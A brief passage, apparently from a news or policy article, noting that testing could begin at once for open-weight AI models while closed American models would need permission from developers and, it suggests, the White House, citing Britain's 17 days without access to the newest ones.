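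This could start at once for open-weight models. Testing closed American models would require permission from their developers and, judging by the 17 days Britain went without access to the newest ones, from the White House.
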